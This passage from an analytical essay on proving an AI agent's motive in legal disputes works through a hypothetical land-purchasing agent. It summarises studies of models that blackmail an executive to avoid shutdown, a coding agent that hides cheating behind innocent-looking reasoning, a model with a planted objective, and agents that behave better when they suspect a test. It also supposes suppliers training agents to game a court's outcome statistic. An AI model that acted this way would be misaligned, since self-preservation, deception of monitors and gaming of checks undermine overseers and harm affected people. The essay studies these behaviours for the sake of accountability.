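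Even a firm statement of motive may have little to do with the act. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied four open-weight models in the fictional company where an AI can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an executive. Some chains of thought that ended in blackmail contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which reads like a confession. The researchers tested whether such sentences made a difference by resampling the reasoning:

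1. They took a chain of thought that had ended in blackmail and chose one sentence.
2. They deleted that sentence and everything after it, then had the model continue from that point 100 times.
3. Models often restate a deleted idea later, so they repeated the deletion until the idea stayed away.
4. They compared what the model did without the idea with what it did when the sentence was present.

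They measured the difference as a Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

where p(x) is the share of responses of type x, such as a veiled threat or explicit blackmail, without the idea, and q(x) is the share with it. A value of zero means that removing the idea changed nothing. For self-preservation, the values were about 0.001 to 0.003. In a choice between two outcomes that starts at 50%, that is a shift of only 2 to 4 percentage points. The idea also went away easily, after one to four deletions. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more.

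Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and do not claim it shows that self-preservation played no part. Their method works only on text, and a model could represent a motive internally even without the sentence. Likewise, if an expert deleted the land agent's remark about pleasing the developer and the recommendation stayed the same, she would have shown only that the recommendation didn't depend on the remark, and the developer's letter could still have influenced the agent in another way.

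### Finding the steps that mattered

Resampling takes a lot of computing. An alternative is to have an expert read the trace and pick out the important steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compared steps that looked important with steps that measurably changed the answer. The text was a fair guide to the steps that mattered in wrong answers, but hardly a guide in correct ones. An expert's reading would therefore be of little help to the landowner if her parcel really does drain well, because the agent's reasoning will then resemble a correct answer.

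An easier experiment is to change a detail in the reasoning. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) slightly alters the numbers in a model's steps and checks whether the answer changes. It calls a step "decorative" if the step has little effect on the answer. An expert could lower the flood estimate in the land agent's reasoning and have the agent continue. If the agent still recommended the parcel when the estimate no longer supported doing so, the estimate was probably not a real reason for the recommendation.

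But the expert should be wary of inserting whole sentences of her own into the agent's reasoning. Macar and colleagues tried to deter blackmail by adding doubts and ethical objections to a model's reasoning. Sentences written by hand or borrowed from other models had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point worked much better, and eliminated blackmail in some cases. An expert who relied on her own wording might therefore wrongly conclude that the agent's reasoning had no influence on its decision.

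She may also find no decisive step. Anwar and colleagues looked for stretches of reasoning that clearly changed the probability of the model's eventual answer by more than 10 percentage points. On 100 everyday moral disputes, only 15% of the traces from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, contained one. In the others, the answer may have been settled before the reasoning began, or many small steps may have added up to it.

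Macar and colleagues found the second pattern when a hint influenced a model that never mentioned it. They copied the opening sentences of 40 such chains of thought into fresh prompts without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Models that had seen the hint wrote "Wait" 30% less often. They call this "nudged reasoning" and point out that it may contain no single lie for a monitor to catch. An expert could copy the land agent's reasoning into files that don't mention the developer and look for the same gradual drift towards the parcel.

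### Re-running the decision

Resampling tests whether a thought mattered. To test whether the developer's interest mattered, the expert can change that fact and have the agent reason again from the start. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) regard this as the great advantage of algorithms over people in discrimination cases.

Researchers already test models for bias by changing details in job applications. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models identical résumés under different names and compared their assessments. *Biases in the Blind Spot* varied one fact at a time and detected racial or ethnic bias associated with Black-sounding names in five models, although their reasoning did not mention it. The effects were small, at 3–5%. An expert would need about 2,500 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting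 a difference of 4 percentage points in a decision that could go either way.

In the land case, suppose the expert runs the agent 200 times on each of four versions of the files, with these invented results:

| Version of the files | Runs that recommend the landowner's parcel |
|---|---|
| Original, with the developer's letter about her parcel | 124 (62%) |
| Letter removed | 70 (35%) |
| Letter replaced by one from an unrelated firm | 72 (36%) |
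| Developer's letter rewritten to ask for the parcel next door | 38 (19%) |

Removing the letter lowers the share by 27 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The third row suggests that the agent wasn't merely reacting to having a letter in the file. In the fourth row, the agent's preference seems to change with the developer's.

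This is strong evidence that the letter influenced the agent, but it does not quite satisfy the but-for test. Of the 124 runs that chose the parcel when the letter was included, about 70 would have done so anyway. The letter accounts for the other 54, or 44%. If the original decision was a typical run, the chance that it depended on the letter is therefore less than even. The figure would pass 50% only if the letter more than doubled the share of runs that chose the parcel.

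The calculation assumes that the letter never deters the agent from choosing the parcel. If it sometimes does, perhaps because the agent grows wary of favouritism, then more than 54 of the 124 depended on the letter, and 44% is a minimum. The landowner would do better under *Mt. Healthy*, which requires the authority to prove that the agent would have chosen the parcel anyway. On these results, the chance of that is at most 56%.

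### What can spoil a re-run

Suppose the developer's letter also mentioned that the parcel is empty and has good road access, both of which make drainage works cheaper. Removing the letter removed those facts too. The expert therefore moves them into an engineer's memo that doesn't name the developer, and the agent recommends the parcel in 118 runs out of 200. Chance could easily explain the difference from the original 124, so the agent seems to have responded to the facts and not to the developer. The rewritten letter in the last row could also have misled the expert if it described the parcel next door as empty and accessible.

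A re-run can also fail because the agent suspects a test and behaves better than usual. The original files don't carry this risk, since the agent has already worked with them once, but an altered file may contain something odd that reveals the test, such as a reply to a missing letter. The expert could first replay a few hundred past decisions without changes and check whether the results match the record. If they do, the testing set-up is probably not affecting the agent, and any remaining risk comes from her alterations.

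She also needs to re-run the same version of the agent. A supplier may have updated the model, its instructions or the settings that control how much its answers vary, and a later version might not repeat what the earlier one did. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the law should require companies to store every component of an algorithm, including the training data. The training data matter because re-running the agent without the letter doesn't remove any preference it learned in training.

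### Comparing like cases

A learned preference should still show in the agent's past recommendations, which the landowner may be able to obtain without the model. As in *Foster v. Chatman*, she can look for cases that differ in little except the suspect factor. Suppose her expert finds 40 pairs of parcels with similar flood risk and cost. The developer wanted only one parcel in each pair, and the agent recommended that parcel in 31 of them. If the agent had no preference either way, it would recommend the developer's choice in 31 or more pairs about once in 3,000 tries.

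The supplier will object that the developer buys large, single-owner riverside plots, which any drainage scheme would favour. The expert could respond by also matching the plots on size, location and ownership. But if the agent learned to favour the developer by favouring large riverside plots, this stricter matching would hide the preference she is looking for. If she leaves those features out, she can't rule out the supplier's innocent explanation. She can't use statistics to decide which comparison is fair. She needs evidence about whether size and ownership improve drainage, and about why the training score rewarded them.

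### Judging algorithms by their results

Some scholars think courts should rely on comparisons like these instead of looking for a motive. American employment law already has such a rule, called disparate impact. Under *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer can be liable, whatever its intentions, for a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, unless the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business.

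Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that this rule suits algorithms better than the human decision-makers it was written for. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, so differences between groups are easier to measure. Anyone with access can rerun it and test whether a fairer version would work as well. They also call it "flat" because it is a single process, without a manager's moods, habits and prejudices. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), a huge group of employees failed because they could not identify a common practice behind thousands of managers' separate decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, the court described the company's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy".

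On this view, it matters little that nobody can see inside the model. Courts developed disparate impact to deal with human decision-makers, whom Kim and Eisler call "the original black box". Opacity may even hurt the employer, which has to justify a practice that its own engineers cannot explain. A rule based on results would also work despite much of the concealment that defeats a monitor. For example, OpenAI's second coding agent wrote innocent-looking reasoning, but the original tests still exposed its cheating.

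The claim about flatness is too strong for agents built on language models. The model with the planted objective recommended chocolate partly to please reward models and partly from a separate habit, which looks like two overlapping motives. Kim and Eisler also describe algorithms' outputs as deterministic, although they accept that a language model's answers vary and argue that the overall pattern stays stable. The pattern is stable only while the supplier leaves the model unchanged. But an outcome test doesn't depend on flatness, because it can measure the combined effect of several motives without separating them.

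Kleinberg and colleagues would look at both a system's results and the choices people made in building it. They distinguish the algorithm that scores applicants from the training algorithm that produces it, and recommend asking what outcome the training algorithm was set to optimize and what data it used. In the land case, these questions would lead an investigator directly to the score that counted the developer's land. They add that an algorithm, unlike a person, has "no ulterior motives". That reasonably describes the programs they had in mind, which predict outcomes such as an applicant's future sales. It is harder to accept for an agent that can plan and may have learned a goal its designers never wrote down.

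Outcome rules have an access problem too. Kim and Eisler think few cases under these rules succeed because applicants often don't know that an algorithm rejected them and see only their own result. The plaintiff in *Mobley* applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was rejected every time, once in under an hour. Kim and Eisler propose letting testers submit fictitious applications, making companies report outcomes by group, and giving regulators the right to audit the totals. However, a Justice Department memo of June 2026 indicated that the Trump administration would no longer pursue disparate impact claims, though a later government could reverse that. Correcting a disparity may also require designers to consider race, which the Supreme Court now rarely permits.

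### What a rule about results leaves out

The landowner could not use disparate impact law as it stands, because people whose land a developer wants are not a protected group. A legislature could write an equivalent rule requiring an authority to justify its purchases if they keep benefiting one company. That rule would catch some honest authorities, since the company might own land where floods occur. It would also do little for an owner whose parcel was the first the agent took for the developer, because a pattern only shows across many decisions.

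A rule that sets an objective condition, such as a real need for drainage, works for a single decision. *LTL* shows that such a rule can work well when the condition is central to the issue, as financial distress is in bankruptcy. *Whren* shows that it is weak when the condition is easy to meet. Most drivers eventually break some traffic rule, so an officer who wants to search a car can wait for a lawful excuse. Similarly, an agent that can choose among dozens of adequate drainage sites can pick the developer's site every time without breaking the rule.

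Suppliers might also train their agents to satisfy whichever statistic a court uses. If the test compares how often an authority buys land the developer wants with how often it buys other land, an agent could pass by recommending a few pointless purchases elsewhere. The landowner would still lose her parcel for the developer's benefit.

Finally, some laws require honest reasons as well as acceptable results. The only fault in the census decision was its contrived explanation, so a court that could consider only results and objective conditions would have had no ground for sending the decision back.
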